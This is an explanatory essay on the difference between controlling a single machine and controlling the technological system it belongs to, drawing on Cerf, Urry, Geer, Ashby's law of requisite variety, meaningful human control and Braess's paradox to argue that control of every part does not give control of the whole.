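# Controlling a machine and controlling the technological system it belongs to

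## Machines, types of machine and technological systems

Philosophers, historians and economists study both who decides what a device does and who decides whether the system of devices, firms, rules and habits around it continues, how large it grows and where it goes next. Someone can control a device without controlling the system around it. A householder can switch off a router, the box that passes data between a home and the rest of the network, by unplugging it. Nobody can switch off the Internet this way, although it consists largely of routers and the links between them.

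The writer Mark Stevenson once asked Vint Cerf, one of the computer scientists who built the Internet, whether anyone could turn all of it off. In an answer carried by the American public broadcaster GBH, Cerf said the Internet would stop if every one of the world's tens of thousands of service providers decided one day to shut down its routers. A full shutdown is therefore technically possible, but it "would require cooperative action that's extremely unlikely". Cerf added that hostile actions occur every day and can disable parts of the network, but that as far as he knew nobody had shut down the entire system since its launch in January 1983.

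Cerf's obstacle is social, because although every router has an owner who can stop it, nobody can get all the owners to do so on the same day. The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes open networking, contrasts the Internet with the telephone network, which in most countries a single company runs for years at a time. Service providers, companies, universities and governments each run their own piece of the Internet, and common open standards let the pieces communicate. Because of this openness, newcomers can offer services without a central authority's permission, and no central authority could shut down the whole Internet.

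### The vehicle, the petrol car and the car system

"The car" can mean at least three things, and a claim about controlling it may be true of one and false of another.

A technology instance is one particular device or installation, such as the blue hatchback parked outside a certain house. The car's owner decides whether it runs, and a scrapyard can destroy it in a minute.

A technology type is the kind to which instances belong, here the petrol car. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* distinguishes a "cutter", which is anything that cuts, from a knife, which cuts in one particular way. A wire, a welding torch and a water jet are also cutters. Engineers call the way a device achieves its function its operational principle, and most of the kinds they work with depend on that principle as well as on purpose. A petrol car and an electric car do the same job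 but belong to different types by this test, since one burns fuel in cylinders and the other draws on a battery. The type would survive the scrapping of every hatchback in the street, because people would still know how to build petrol cars and would still want them.

A technological system comprises the connected machines, people, organisations, rules and habits that make a type of machine work and keep it in use. For the petrol car, these include roads and the crews who mend them, refineries, filling stations, insurers, driving examiners, traffic law, suburbs whose residents cannot walk to a shop, and the jobs of the people who build, fuel, sell and repair the vehicles. In *The ‘System’ of Automobility*, the sociologist John Urry (2004) treated this system as self-reproducing, meaning that its operation keeps creating the conditions for more of it. In an earlier paper, *Inhabiting the Car*,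 Urry (2002) described the car as combining flexibility with coercion. A driver can leave at any hour for any address, but a household in a suburb laid out for drivers more or less has to drive.

Machines, types of machine and technological systems do not always change or disappear together. If electric cars replaced every petrol car, a type of machine would disappear, but the roads, suburbs, insurers and driving test would carry on much as before. Someone who wants to "get rid of the car" therefore has to say whether they mean a vehicle, a type of engine or a way of arranging towns.

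In *Technological Autonomy* (Cyborgology, 2012), Doug Hill argues that people can literally turn their machines off but in practice are unable to, because their jobs and food depend on the internal combustion engine. He writes that Americans would be better off if they stopped driving tomorrow, but that life as they know it would collapse if they did. An overnight stop would plausibly be ruinous, but it does not follow that people could not give up petrol cars over thirty years. Hill takes the dependence as evidence that technology has become autonomous, a much larger thesis that Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner had argued before him. Whether or not that thesis is right, how easily a driver can switch off a car is no guide to how hard it would be to stop the system the car belongs to.

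### Where a system ends

It is harder to say where the car system ends than where a hatchback does. Refineries seem to belong to the system, but it is unclear whether oil fields do, or the navies that guard tanker routes.

The German philosopher Günter Ropohl gave the general reason for the difficulty. Systems, according to Ropohl, in *Philosophy of Socio-Technical Systems*, are models that people make of real things. Formally he writes a system as four sets,

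S = {A, F, K, P}

where A contains the attributes that an observer can record from outside (inputs, outputs and internal states), F the functions that connect those attributes, K the parts and P the relations between the parts. Any part in K may itself be a system with parts of its own, which makes it a subsystem, and S may in turn be a part of some larger supersystem. The formula does not fix the level at which to begin. The investigator chooses the scale and the items to suit the purpose, though Ropohl insists that such models are relative without being arbitrary. They have to be consistent, and they have to stand up to evidence where evidence applies. A model of the petrol car system that left out fuel would simply be a bad model.

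*Treating socio-technical systems as engineering systems* (Kroes, Franssen and colleagues, 2004) describes the same nesting in aviation, where a tyre is a component of an airliner and an airliner is a component of civil aviation. The paper likens this arrangement to a set of Russian dolls but explains that the comparison is misleading, because the dolls differ only in size, whereas the higher levels of a technical hierarchy differ in kind from the lower ones. A landing gear works, at first sight, without anybody's help, while an airliner needs pilots, and civil aviation also needs controllers, mechanics, licensing bodies, insurers, banks and law.

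Kroes and his co-authors propose that a system should include whatever it needs for its intended function and that somebody can design. In aviation, this includes licensing rules but not the weather, which aviation depends on but nobody designs. The rule partly guards against drawing the boundary wherever is convenient. Engineers may find it practical to treat law and economics as surroundings, but that reflects the existing division of labour between professions, which may itself be part of the trouble.

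Where an analyst draws a system's boundary can reverse the answer to whether it can be controlled. Cerf's answer concerned the global Internet. Within its own borders, a single government can often do what he thought extremely unlikely. In January 2026 the Iranian authorities imposed a near-total blackout during protests, and the Taliban had ordered a nationwide shutdown in Afghanistan the previous autumn, as allAfrica reported. Access Now's *Resilience and resistance* (2026) reports at least 313 deliberate shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most that the digital-rights coalition behind the count had ever recorded. This does not contradict Cerf, because the Internet kept running elsewhere when Iran was cut off. But an analyst who includes only what one authority commands will find the system easier to control than one who includes the whole world, where control is nearly impossible. A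 sensible boundary includes whatever would have to change for the outcome in question to change.

Another boundary question is whether people's conduct counts as part of a technology. Hill describes a split among philosophers of technology between those who use the word narrowly, to mean tools, and those who use it broadly. Joseph Pitt, on the narrow side, worries about what people will do with a machine, or fail to do in assessment and planning, but finds nothing frightening in the machine itself. Thomas Misa, on the broad side, uses "technology" as shorthand for the networks of people and devices that span society. On Pitt's view, a working off switch largely settles whether a machine is under control, and the rest depends on human choices, which Misa counts as part of the technology. The dispute is at least partly about words. Both could agree that a machine with a perfect switch may belong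 to a system that nobody controls well, and separate words for the device and the system make it possible to say so without taking a side.

### Systems that contain people

The Delft philosophers think a large system differs from a large machine because of the people inside it, so better engineering would not eventually bring it under the same sort of control.

An ordinary artefact is a single object that a particular person uses for a particular purpose. In *Sociotechnical Systems*, Franssen and Kroes point out that road networks and electricity grids instead have many diffuse users, whose purposes may be quite different. It is also unclear whether the hardware alone forms a system. Kroes and colleagues find no obvious technical relation connecting a runway, a luggage belt and a booking computer. A set of organisations and rules connects them, which is why the philosophers call the whole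 system socio-technical.

People relate to a technological system in several ways at once. A woman who drives herself to work is the user of the car, because the journey serves her purpose. She is also a component of it, because the car cannot get to work without somebody steering. Engineers can in principle automate her role as a component, as they did with the autopilot, but automating her role as a user would be absurd, since a transport system with artificial passengers would transport nobody. Other people stand outside the system and write its specification, as designers of ordinary artefacts do.

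The fourth role breaks with traditional engineering because people who work inside the system also redesign it while it runs, which machine parts such as turbine blades do not do. To illustrate Kroes's general point, an airline might change its booking rules, a controller might find a quicker way to hand over a flight, or a regulator might rewrite the training syllabus. Training and instructions reduce this difference between people and machine parts but do not remove it. In a lecture announced on the Dutch engineering society KIVI's page *sociotechnical systems*, Franssen observed that engineers can design the roles people fill but cannot design the people, who never coincide with their roles and usually have several. Engineers also make use of this, since a human operator who can depart from instructions is a safeguard when the equipment fails.

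A designer can test a landing gear against its function because everyone agrees what that function is. An airline, a freight company, the city government and the people under the flight path will each describe the function of an airport differently. Kroes and colleagues hold that, in general, none of these parties can impose its view on the others. They conclude that people have to give up the idea of designing and controlling such a system from one central view of its function. They admit that this damages their own rule for drawing the system's boundary, which relied on an intended function to decide what was inside.

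The argument that technological systems escape central design is strongest for systems with many owners. A telephone network run by one national company is closer to an artefact than the Internet is, because one head office can set its purpose and order it to change. Staff and customers still alter how the network works, but somebody has the authority to overrule them. How far a system escapes central design therefore has to be determined case by case.

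### Refusing a device and remaining in the system

Someone who distrusts a technological system can sometimes leave it by refusing the device. The computer-security specialist Dan Geer, for example, has never owned a television and is no worse off for it. But in *Resolved*, a 2013 article in the professional computing magazine Communications of the ACM, he argued that nobody can refuse the Internet in this way.

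Geer based the argument on transitivity. A relation is transitive when it passes along a chain. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl. Geer claims that dependence on the Internet passes along this way. A person at the end of a dirt road who has never been online still buys nails and gasoline from people who could not stay in business without the Internet, and so depends on it too. Dependence on television is not transitive. A year earlier, in *The Future of Security*, Geer had written only that it "may no longer be possible" to live without depending on the Internet, but by 2013 he had dropped the "may".

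At the time, about one American adult in five did not use the Internet, and nearly half of them told the Pew Research Center that the main reason was that it wasn't relevant to them. On Geer's account, they were mistaken. In his own case, the firm that held his pension savings would take instructions online or by telephone but not in a signed letter. A small local bank agreed to shut off online access to his account, but he wrote that a large payroll company would refuse a similar request about its online tax forms.

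The difference between television and the Internet is an enormous one of degree, and less a matter of logic than Geer's wording suggests. One person's dependence on a technology passes to another only where the technology is an input to what the first supplies to the second. A shopkeeper devoted to television may lose it and still sell as many nails, but he can't keep selling them if he loses the connection through which he orders stock and takes payment. Television is an input to some things, such as the sales of a firm that advertises nowhere else, and the Internet is an input to a great many.

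Dependence can also weaken along the chain when someone in it has another way of doing the job. Geer describes a total computer outage in 2002 at Beth Israel, a Harvard teaching hospital. The hospital got through it by returning to manual methods, which was possible because some staff were old enough to have worked that way before. Geer concludes that people who refuse to use the Internet are useful to everyone else, because they give institutions a reason to preserve the older methods.

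A harder case is a woman who owns no smartphone but whose bank, doctor and employer all need her to have one. "Need" could mean two things here.

Her bank, surgery and employer could each need her to have a smartphone. The bank confirms payments through one app, the surgery takes bookings through another, and the employer posts shifts on a third. She has complete control over the device, since nobody can make her buy it and she could switch it off, but by refusing it she gives up an account, a doctor and a wage. Each institution has set its condition directly, so transitivity is not involved, and a legislature could forbid the condition. In his 2018 essay *A Rubicon*, Geer wanted the law to guarantee a full life to people who opt out of digital services. He cited Massachusetts, by his account the only American state that then required merchants to accept cash.

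Suppose she gets such a law, and the bank opens a counter, the surgery answers a landline and the employer pins the shifts to a board. All three may still need smartphones for their own work. The clerk may approve her withdrawal on one, and the doctor may read her test results on one. This is transitive dependence in the strict sense, because she depends on phones she doesn't use. If they fail, the clerk still cannot pay her. A right to opt out that covers only her own dealings with these organisations leaves her about as exposed as the customers with phones. Geer therefore asks for more than a right of access. He wants people to keep analog methods in continuous use, which would have to include methods for the staff's own work.

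Her refusal has some effect, because if enough customers insist on paper, the bank has a reason to employ clerks who can handle it. But she cannot make enough other customers do the same. Controlling a phone, whether hers or the clerk's, also does not determine whether the bank keeps a paper ledger, whether the next surgery to open has a landline, or whether more and more jobs require a phone.

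## What it means to be in control

The woman without a smartphone has complete control over one device and very little over what her bank does with phones. A definition of control should make this difference clear. Even people who write at length about losing control of artificial intelligence often do not define control, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. They define a goal as a state of the world that somebody wants, or a set of such states.

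Each qualification excludes some outcomes from what people control. Nobody can attain faster-than-light travel. A person can win the lottery but cannot do so reliably without cheating. The sun will reliably rise tomorrow, but humanity does not control the sunrise, because it would happen whatever anyone did. Chin and colleagues leave the meanings of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context, because what people can attain changes. A Moon landing was out of reach for nearly all of history but had become plausible by the middle of the twentieth century.

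One awkward result is that people could come to be in control just by wanting less. If the woman gives up on having a bank account and wants only what she can get with cash, she sets attainable goals and reaches them. Chin and colleagues have the materials for a reply, since they separate being in control generally from being in control of a particular goal. Write g for a goal and s for the means of pursuing it. (They call s a "system", in a much wider sense than a technological system.) Let

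f(g, s) = yes

when g is plausible and s is enough to achieve it reliably. Someone is in control of g if they have some s available for which f(g, s) = yes. With g fixed in advance, nobody can gain control of it by lowering their sights.

The same notation distinguishes two levels of control. In instance-level control, g concerns what one device does, including whether it runs. In system-level control, g concerns whether a technological system continues, how large it grows or which direction it takes. Someone may have the means for one level of control but not the other.

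### Four requirements

Chin and colleagues hold that a controller needs the ability to set and reset goals, a working control loop, enough variety of response, and sufficient alignment among the goals of the parts. One of their examples is a parcel delivery company.

The company has to be able to change its goals when they fail or stop being worth pursuing. If bad weather closes a road, it can reroute the parcels, delay them, or cancel the delivery if the alternatives cost too much. Cancelling a delivery may protect a larger goal, such as making a profit. A company that could only repeat its original instructions would be in trouble when a road closed, even if its trucks ran well.

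To be in control, a parcel company also needs a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Its staff find out where the parcels are, decide what to do about the late ones and act. Then they check again, because the situation has changed, partly as a result of what they did. They intervene through routes, schedules and bonuses, not by steering the trucks. These measures make the drivers more likely to do what the company needs.

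Even a control loop that runs perfectly can fail if the controller has too few responses for the things that go wrong. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, proved a limit of this kind in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) and called it the law of requisite variety. He was an early figure in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. By "variety" he meant the number of distinct possibilities, and he illustrated the law with a table of nine disturbances and three responses.

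A heater with the same numbers shows how the law works. Suppose that the temperature outside takes one of nine values, from 0 to 16 °C in steps of two, and that the heater has three settings, which make the room 4, 10 or 16 degrees warmer than the air outside. One good way of using them is this:

| Temperature outside | Heater adds | Temperature in the room |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 or 4 °C | 16 degrees | 16, 18 or 20 °C |
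| 6, 8 or 10 °C | 10 degrees | 16, 18 or 20 °C |
| 12, 14 or 16 °C | 4 degrees | 16, 18 or 20 °C |

The room still takes three different temperatures, and no better use of the settings could reduce that number. On any one setting, each outside temperature produces a different inside temperature, so keeping the room at 20 °C would require a different setting for each outside temperature. The heater has only three settings, so it can keep the room at 20 °C for at most three outside temperatures. At a fourth, the room must be at a different temperature.

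In general, if each response on its own turns different disturbances into different outcomes, then r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. Logarithms turn the division into a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

where V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. How much variety a controller needs depends on the goal. A householder who will accept anything from 16 to 20 °C is in control with three settings, while one who insists on exactly 20 °C needs nine.

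Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objected that the law of requisite variety is a "limited tautology" rather than a general law, and that designers who take it for an empirical truth may miss options. Ashby would have accepted part of this, since he wrote that the law owes nothing to experiment and is about possible arrangements in a table. Whether the condition on the table holds in a real case remains open. A tortoise's shell, one of Ashby's own examples, meets many different bites and blows with the same response. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on the Principia Cybernetica website, allows for such buffering by subtracting a further constant K from the right-hand side. Thick walls would buffer the heated room in roughly the same way. The law therefore gives a reason to count a controller's responses before calling it adequate, but it doesn't prove that large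 systems are uncontrollable.

Ashby also applied the law to politics. He reckoned that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to only one man-power, though people commonly said his control over the country was total. A ruler can get round this limit by acting through other people, who notice and deal with things that he cannot, but then their goals start to matter.

Chin and colleagues call two goals aligned when pursuing one helps to achieve the other, and misaligned when pursuing one puts the other at risk. Goals need to be aligned only where they affect each other. A delivery company need not care whether a driver wants to learn the guitar, so long as he practises outside working hours. More alignment is not always better, because enforcing it usually reduces variety. If a company dictates every turn, its drivers will be stuck when a road closes. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher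 Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which an institution may have to give up some control at lower levels to keep control of its larger aims.

### Control over an object

People usually speak of control over something, such as a car or a dog, and *A new control problem?* (Nyholm, 2022) uses this ordinary idea. Control over an object can be direct or indirect. A woman controls her car's direction directly when she drives and indirectly when she tells a chauffeur where to turn. Control can also be robust or fragile. A skilled driver keeps control in bad weather and when tired, while a less skilled driver may keep it only on a dry road after a good night's sleep.

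Nyholm lists five aspects of control:

- whether the thing follows one's values, wishes or instructions;
- how well one understands it;
- whether one can monitor it;
- how easily and precisely one can intervene;
- whether one can change or stop it.

A person who had all five in full, in every circumstance, would have maximal control. More often, several people share each of the five, and none of them has very much.

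Control over an object is not always enough to achieve a goal. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a farmer has a great harvest but goes hungry because he cannot cook. Control over his fields is only part of the means he needs to feed himself. In other cases, control over an object isn't even necessary. A householder can reliably light the kitchen by pressing a switch, without any control over a power station.

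Nyholm doubts that more control is always better. He borrows a case from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which someone in a self-driving car on a highway tells it to stop. A car that obeyed every order directly might halt in the middle of traffic and cause a major crash. Nyholm also has an ethical reason, which is that self-control is often admirable but control over another adult is usually wrong, with slavery as the extreme case. He extends this worry to humanoid robots. He doubts they will ever be persons, but he thinks that complete control over a machine that looks and behaves like a person may symbolise something bad.

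The ethical worry seems stronger for technological systems than for robots, because they contain actual people. Complete control over the car system would include control over where people live and how they get to work. Many people who want somebody to steer that system would object to such complete control.

### Meaningful human control

A further question is who should answer for what a machine does. In the international debate over autonomous weapons, many governments and campaigners called for "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing. They thought that having a person present, or "in the loop", was not enough, since that person might only push a button by reflex when a light comes on.

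Tracking requires the machine's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts, so that the machine would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It gave good results, but it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures and none of the husky pictures. It would therefore have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

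Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the machine be in a position to understand both what the machine can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for it.

In theory, a system with many operators can meet both conditions. The reasons it responds to may be those of designers, legislators or policy-makers as well as those of whoever is at the controls, and one well-placed person is enough for tracing. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) treats the account as designed for systems that many people build and run. According to *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), meaningful human control of drone swarms has to be distributed over many layers and cannot be held by a single operator.

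Control can also fail when a system has many operators. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly how limited a weapon is but think its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing requires one person to both understand the weapon and accept responsibility for its use, but here the two are split between the programmers and the commanders.

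Tracking is even harder to settle, because someone has to decide whose reasons count. An army has a chain of command to decide this, but civil aviation has no equivalent, and airlines, regulators and people living near airports disagree about what an airport is for. Every airliner might be under meaningful human control even though no one is in a position to answer for the total number of airliners.

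In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) distinguish between near and distant reasons. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to every near reason to slow down, merge or yield, and still fail to follow a distant one, such as its passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Baum, Kiener and colleagues apply the distinction to AI agents, software that carries out long tasks with little supervision. They propose that people control these agents mostly before and after a task, by setting the terms and then inspecting the results. A person can therefore be in control without acting from moment to moment, as long as the distant reasons reach the machine in some form.

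### A thermostat, a taxi and a traffic jam

A thermostat senses the temperature, decides and intervenes, and in mild weather its heater has enough variety. But it cannot choose its own goal, so by Chin and colleagues' definition the householder is in control and the thermostat is part of the means. Ashby similarly distinguished a regulator, which holds a value steady, from a controller, which chooses the value. The two depend on each other, since a perfect regulator gives the controller complete control over the outcome. But a thermostat follows only the temperature set on its dial, so it will heat an empty house all week to the temperature the owner chose for a guest.

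A taxi passenger controls the route indirectly and, on an ordinary day, also controls whether she achieves her goal of arriving. Her control is fragile because it lasts only as long as the driver is able and willing to follow her instructions. The driver controls the car directly, though somebody else may own it. Ownership is a right to decide what happens, but it does not guarantee the ability to make it happen. An owner asleep at home has no control over the journey, while a thief who drove off in the taxi would control the car without owning it.

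A driver stuck in a traffic jam has full instance-level control. The steering, brakes and ignition all work, and she can switch off the engine, but she cannot reach a nine o'clock meeting on time. She can see the queue and knows what she wants, but nothing she can do will move it. Her satnav may predict her arrival to the minute, but that doesn't give her control over when she arrives. She is also one of the causes of the jam, since her car holds up the cars behind, but contributing to it doesn't let her choose whether it happens. All the drivers together had the collective ability to prevent the jam by staying at home, but she could not have prevented it alone.

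She can still change her goal. If she phones her colleagues to ask them to start the meeting later, she influences them, but they may not agree. Influence becomes control when it reliably brings about what the person has chosen. If her colleagues always move meetings when she asks, she controls when the meetings start, although she never controlled the traffic.

### Running, stopping and redirecting

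The operator of an electricity grid has to keep supply and demand constantly in balance. In Europe the current alternates at a frequency of 50 cycles a second. When customers draw more power than the power stations supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and when they draw less, it rises. Staff and automatic equipment correct these changes from second to second by calling for more or less power, and in an emergency they disconnect some customers.

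*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a view of control from safety engineering that closely fits running a system. In this view, a controller keeps a system within set limits and loses control when the system operates outside them. A grid operator who holds the frequency near 50 cycles a second is in control by this measure, but did not decide that there should be a grid or how large it should be.

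Stopping the system is a separate task from running it. The operator could black out a region on purpose, but engineers would set about restoring the current, hospitals would start their own generators, and the operator would soon be fired. Nobody in the control room can decide that society will do without electricity. In the notation above, the operator has an excellent s for the goal of a steady frequency, a fairly good one for a blackout lasting some hours, and none for a society without electricity.

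Redirecting a system means changing what it does or how it develops while it keeps running, for instance by moving it from coal to wind. This takes years and involves investors, planners, regulators and voters. The operator has some influence by saying whether the grid can take a new wind farm, but other people make most of the decisions.

Someone may be able to do one of these without being able to do the others. A saboteur can stop part of a grid that he could not run. A parliament can redirect a grid over twenty years even if none of its members knows how to balance its supply and demand. Nyholm treats changing a thing and stopping it as one aspect of control, which is reasonable for a car but too coarse for a grid.

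The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which Barrett and colleagues quote, defines loss of control as risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition concerns only control of a model, so a company could keep all three abilities over its own model and still have no say in whether its rivals build theirs.

### Control for whom, and at what level

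Chin and colleagues conclude that control is relative to at least two things: who has it and at what level. A delivery company controls whether parcels arrive on time but leaves the steering to the driver, who controls the truck but not the company's prices. Losing control at one level does not always mean losing it at another. A driver who falls ill may lose control of his working day while the company sends someone else and delivers as usual.

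One party can also have control because another has lost it. During the Iranian blackout of January 2026, the authorities controlled whether the national network carried traffic, and the people who depended on it lost control of much of what they did online. A claim that "we" have lost control of a technology is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who has lost control and which goal they can no longer reach.

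### Whether there was any control to lose

Some writers reply that humanity never controlled its technology and so cannot lose control of it. Chin and colleagues cite the computer scientist Edward A. Lee for this objection. In *Are We Losing Control?*, Lee asked why people who can design and regulate technology are still trying to catch up with past disasters, and whether they could even turn the technology off. Lee (2024), in *Are We In Control?*, adds that a chaotic evolutionary process plays a major role in producing technology, alongside deliberate decisions made at the top, and that technology and society shape each other as they develop. Even if every design decision were ethical, that would give little assurance of a good outcome.

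Chin and colleagues also discuss a more radical view, which they find in Watson and Brezovec, who draw on the sociology of Niklas Luhmann. On this view, control over a social system is a fantasy, because the system keeps reproducing itself by its own logic and outsiders can only "perturb" it. Chin and colleagues answer that the recommended alternative, observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, is very close to what they mean by control. This answer is fair only where such shaping reliably produces a result that somebody chose. Whether it does will differ between a school, a stock market and the Internet, and we can't settle the question in advance by defining control.

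The objection works well against the idea that humanity as a whole once had control and has since given it up, but it is a much weaker argument that there is nothing to lose. If control has to be total, nobody has ever controlled even a heater, and Chin and colleagues accept that nobody has absolute control of anything. By any more modest standard, particular people have had control of particular goals. A customer who can no longer manage her account by letter has lost some control, even if no machine has gained it. The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, that people could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them, requires only ordinary losses like this.

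Control is also an ability, and people can have an ability without using it. A country that never tried to change its electricity supply may have been able to all along, and it may later lose that ability.

Lee's point is stronger when people ask to regain control. Nobody chose how many cars the world should have, so anyone who wants that number to be chosen has no earlier arrangement to restore. They would first have to create a body that could make the choice and carry it out.

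## Whether control of every part gives control of the whole

Someone might answer Lee that nobody needs to create such a body, because every car already has a driver. Every router has an owner too, and every power station has an operator. If people control all the machines, it is hard to see what else there could be for them to control. In steps, the argument is:

1. Every machine in the system has somebody who controls it.
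2. The system consists of these machines and the people who control them.
3. So people control the system.

Both premises can be disputed. Some machines run for years with nobody watching them, and a technological system also includes rules, organisations and habits. A defender could reply that rules and habits are only things that people do. But the conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true.

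The sentence "somebody controls every machine" hides the gap, since it can mean two things. Write C(x, m) for "person x controls machine m". The premise is

for every m there is some x such that C(x, m)

and the conclusion needs something closer to

there is some x such that, for every m, C(x, m).

Everybody has a mother, but nobody is the mother of everybody. Logicians call this mistake a quantifier shift.

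A person who controlled every machine in a system might still not control the system. A juggler who can catch any one of nine balls may be unable to keep all nine in the air. Someone who could steer every car in a city by remote control would still have to work out where to send them.

Arguments from parts to wholes are sometimes sound. If every tile in a floor is blue, the floor is blue. Suppose each tenant in a block of forty flats controls a heater, and the only goal is for each tenant to be comfortable. Then there is nothing to control beyond the forty heaters. That changes if the tenants also want to keep the building's total gas bill under some limit, because no tenant's dial sets the total. Control of the whole is harder still when one person's choice affects what others can achieve, as on a road.

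### A shortcut that makes everyone late

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can slow down its traffic. In the usual example, 4,000 drivers travel every morning from a suburb to a city. The northern route begins with a narrow bridge, which takes T/100 minutes to cross when T cars use it, and continues on a wide highway, which takes 45 minutes however many cars there are. The southern route has the same kinds of road in the opposite order.

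If 2,000 drivers take each route, every journey takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes. Traffic settles at this even split because a route with more cars would be slower, and some of its drivers would switch.

The city then opens a free shortcut from the far end of the northern bridge to the near end of the southern one. It is so short that driving it takes almost no time. The first driver to try it crosses both bridges, at about 20 minutes each, and reaches the city in 40 minutes instead of 65. Other drivers follow. Once all 4,000 are crossing both bridges, each crossing takes 40 minutes and the journey takes 80.

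| | Either old route | Both bridges, by the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 drivers on each old route | 65 minutes | about 40 minutes for the first driver to try it |
| All 4,000 drivers on the shortcut | 85 minutes for a driver who goes back | 80 minutes |

No driver gains by changing route alone. Someone who returns to an old route still has to cross one crowded bridge, and spends 45 minutes on a highway instead of 40 on the other bridge. Crossing both bridges is faster whatever other drivers do, because a bridge takes at most 40 minutes, even with every car in the suburb on it, and a highway always takes 45.

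The new road therefore adds 15 minutes to each driver's journey, or 1,000 hours every morning across all 4,000 drivers. Nothing is broken, and every driver has full control of their car and picks the fastest route available, but none of them controls how long the journey takes. Some arms races have a similar structure.

The city may well control the journey time, because it could close the shortcut. But that is a fact about the city, and it can't be inferred from every car having a driver. On a network with no such authority, nobody would control the journey time.

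The example simplifies real traffic, where drivers rarely know travel times so exactly and delays don't grow linearly with the number of cars. People have used Braess's paradox to explain why traffic improved after certain major roads closed, but the argument here doesn't depend on how often that happens. One consistent case in which the premises are true and nobody controls the whole is enough to show that the inference is invalid.

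### What the drivers could do together

A better reply is that the drivers could all ignore the shortcut. If half of them took each of the old routes, every journey would take 65 minutes again. Nothing about the road or the cars prevents this, so the drivers themselves cause the 80-minute journey. On this view, the group has control even though no single driver does.

A group has a collective ability when its members could bring something about by acting together, even if they are unable or unwilling to coordinate. The drivers certainly have such an ability, but it is less clear whether it amounts to control.

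Political philosophers often judge what somebody could do by asking what would happen if they tried. *Feasibility* (2016), a working paper from Oxford, quotes Brennan and Southwood's definition of feasibility as "reasonable probability of success conditional upon trying". The test is easy to apply to one driver who wants to reach the city, but it is much harder to say what would count as 4,000 strangers trying. If trying means that each takes an assigned route, success is certain. If it means that each separately does something to shorten everybody's journey, a driver who goes back to the northern route just arrives five minutes later. Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What 'We'?*, makes the same complaint about asking whether "university students" would succeed in protesting if they tried. The political theorist Zofia Stemplowska likewise argues, in *Feasibility: Individual and Collective*, that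 some requirements on groups seem feasible but are not.

"They could choose otherwise" is also ambiguous. It may mean that a better joint strategy exists, that the drivers know what it is, that they can rely on one another to follow it, or that some body can choose it for them. Some of these can be true of a group when others are not.

**Knowing the strategy.** Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, give a logic for separating the existence of a strategy from knowledge of it. A traveller reaches a fork where a sign says that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, without saying which is which. She has a strategy for reaching prosperity, since one of the two roads goes there, and she knows that she has one. She doesn't know how to use it. Where p stands for reaching prosperity, they write these facts as

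S p, K S p, and not H p

with S for having a strategy, K for knowing and H for knowing how.

The same thing can happen to a group with complete power over a decision. In another of their examples, three people vote left or right and the majority wins, so any two of them can fix the result. Suppose two of them want an outcome that requires a left vote in one situation and a right vote in another, and they can't tell which situation they are in. They know they can get the outcome by voting together, but they don't know which way to vote.

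Naumov and Tao credit a group with distributed knowledge, which is whatever its members would know if they pooled all their information. This standard is sensible for a committee in one room but generous for 4,000 drivers who have never spoken to one another, some of whom know the delay on one bridge and some the delay on the other. By this standard, the group might know how to shorten the journey even when no individual driver does.

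Even if a newspaper printed the whole calculation and everyone read it, people might be unable to act on it because they could not trust one another. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *The Feasibility of Collectives' Actions*, describes a group with this problem when she asks whether the German army could have overthrown Hitler. The army had weapons, training and physical access to him. But informants were everywhere and the penalty for treason was death, so a soldier who looked for allies would soon have confided in an informant. She holds that a group has an ability only if each member is able to do their part, and she concludes that the army probably could not have overthrown him.

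"Could not" is a little strong, because some officers did conspire and came close to killing Hitler in July 1944. The plot's failure and the executions that followed fit her account of the risk. In the weak sense of collective ability, which depends only on what would have happened if the soldiers had acted together, the army already had the ability, but that would have been little help to a soldier who didn't know whom he could talk to.

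The drivers' problem is in one way worse than the soldiers', because trust would not solve it. A driver who is sure that everyone else will keep to the old routes can save 25 minutes by taking the shortcut, and one who is sure that everyone else will take the shortcut can still save five minutes by taking it too. The drivers need a way to hold one another to the plan. An honest promise from each of them might be enough, but only if they would keep it even though breaking it would save them 25 minutes every morning.

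Somebody also has to choose between possible plans. With the shortcut closed, everyone takes 65 minutes. A planner could lower the average slightly by letting exactly 500 drivers use the shortcut. Each bridge would then carry 2,250 cars and take 22.5 minutes. The 500 would arrive in 45 minutes and the other 3,500 in 67.5, for an average of about 64.7. No driver can decide by choosing a route whether that small gain is worth the unfairness, or who gets to be among the 500.

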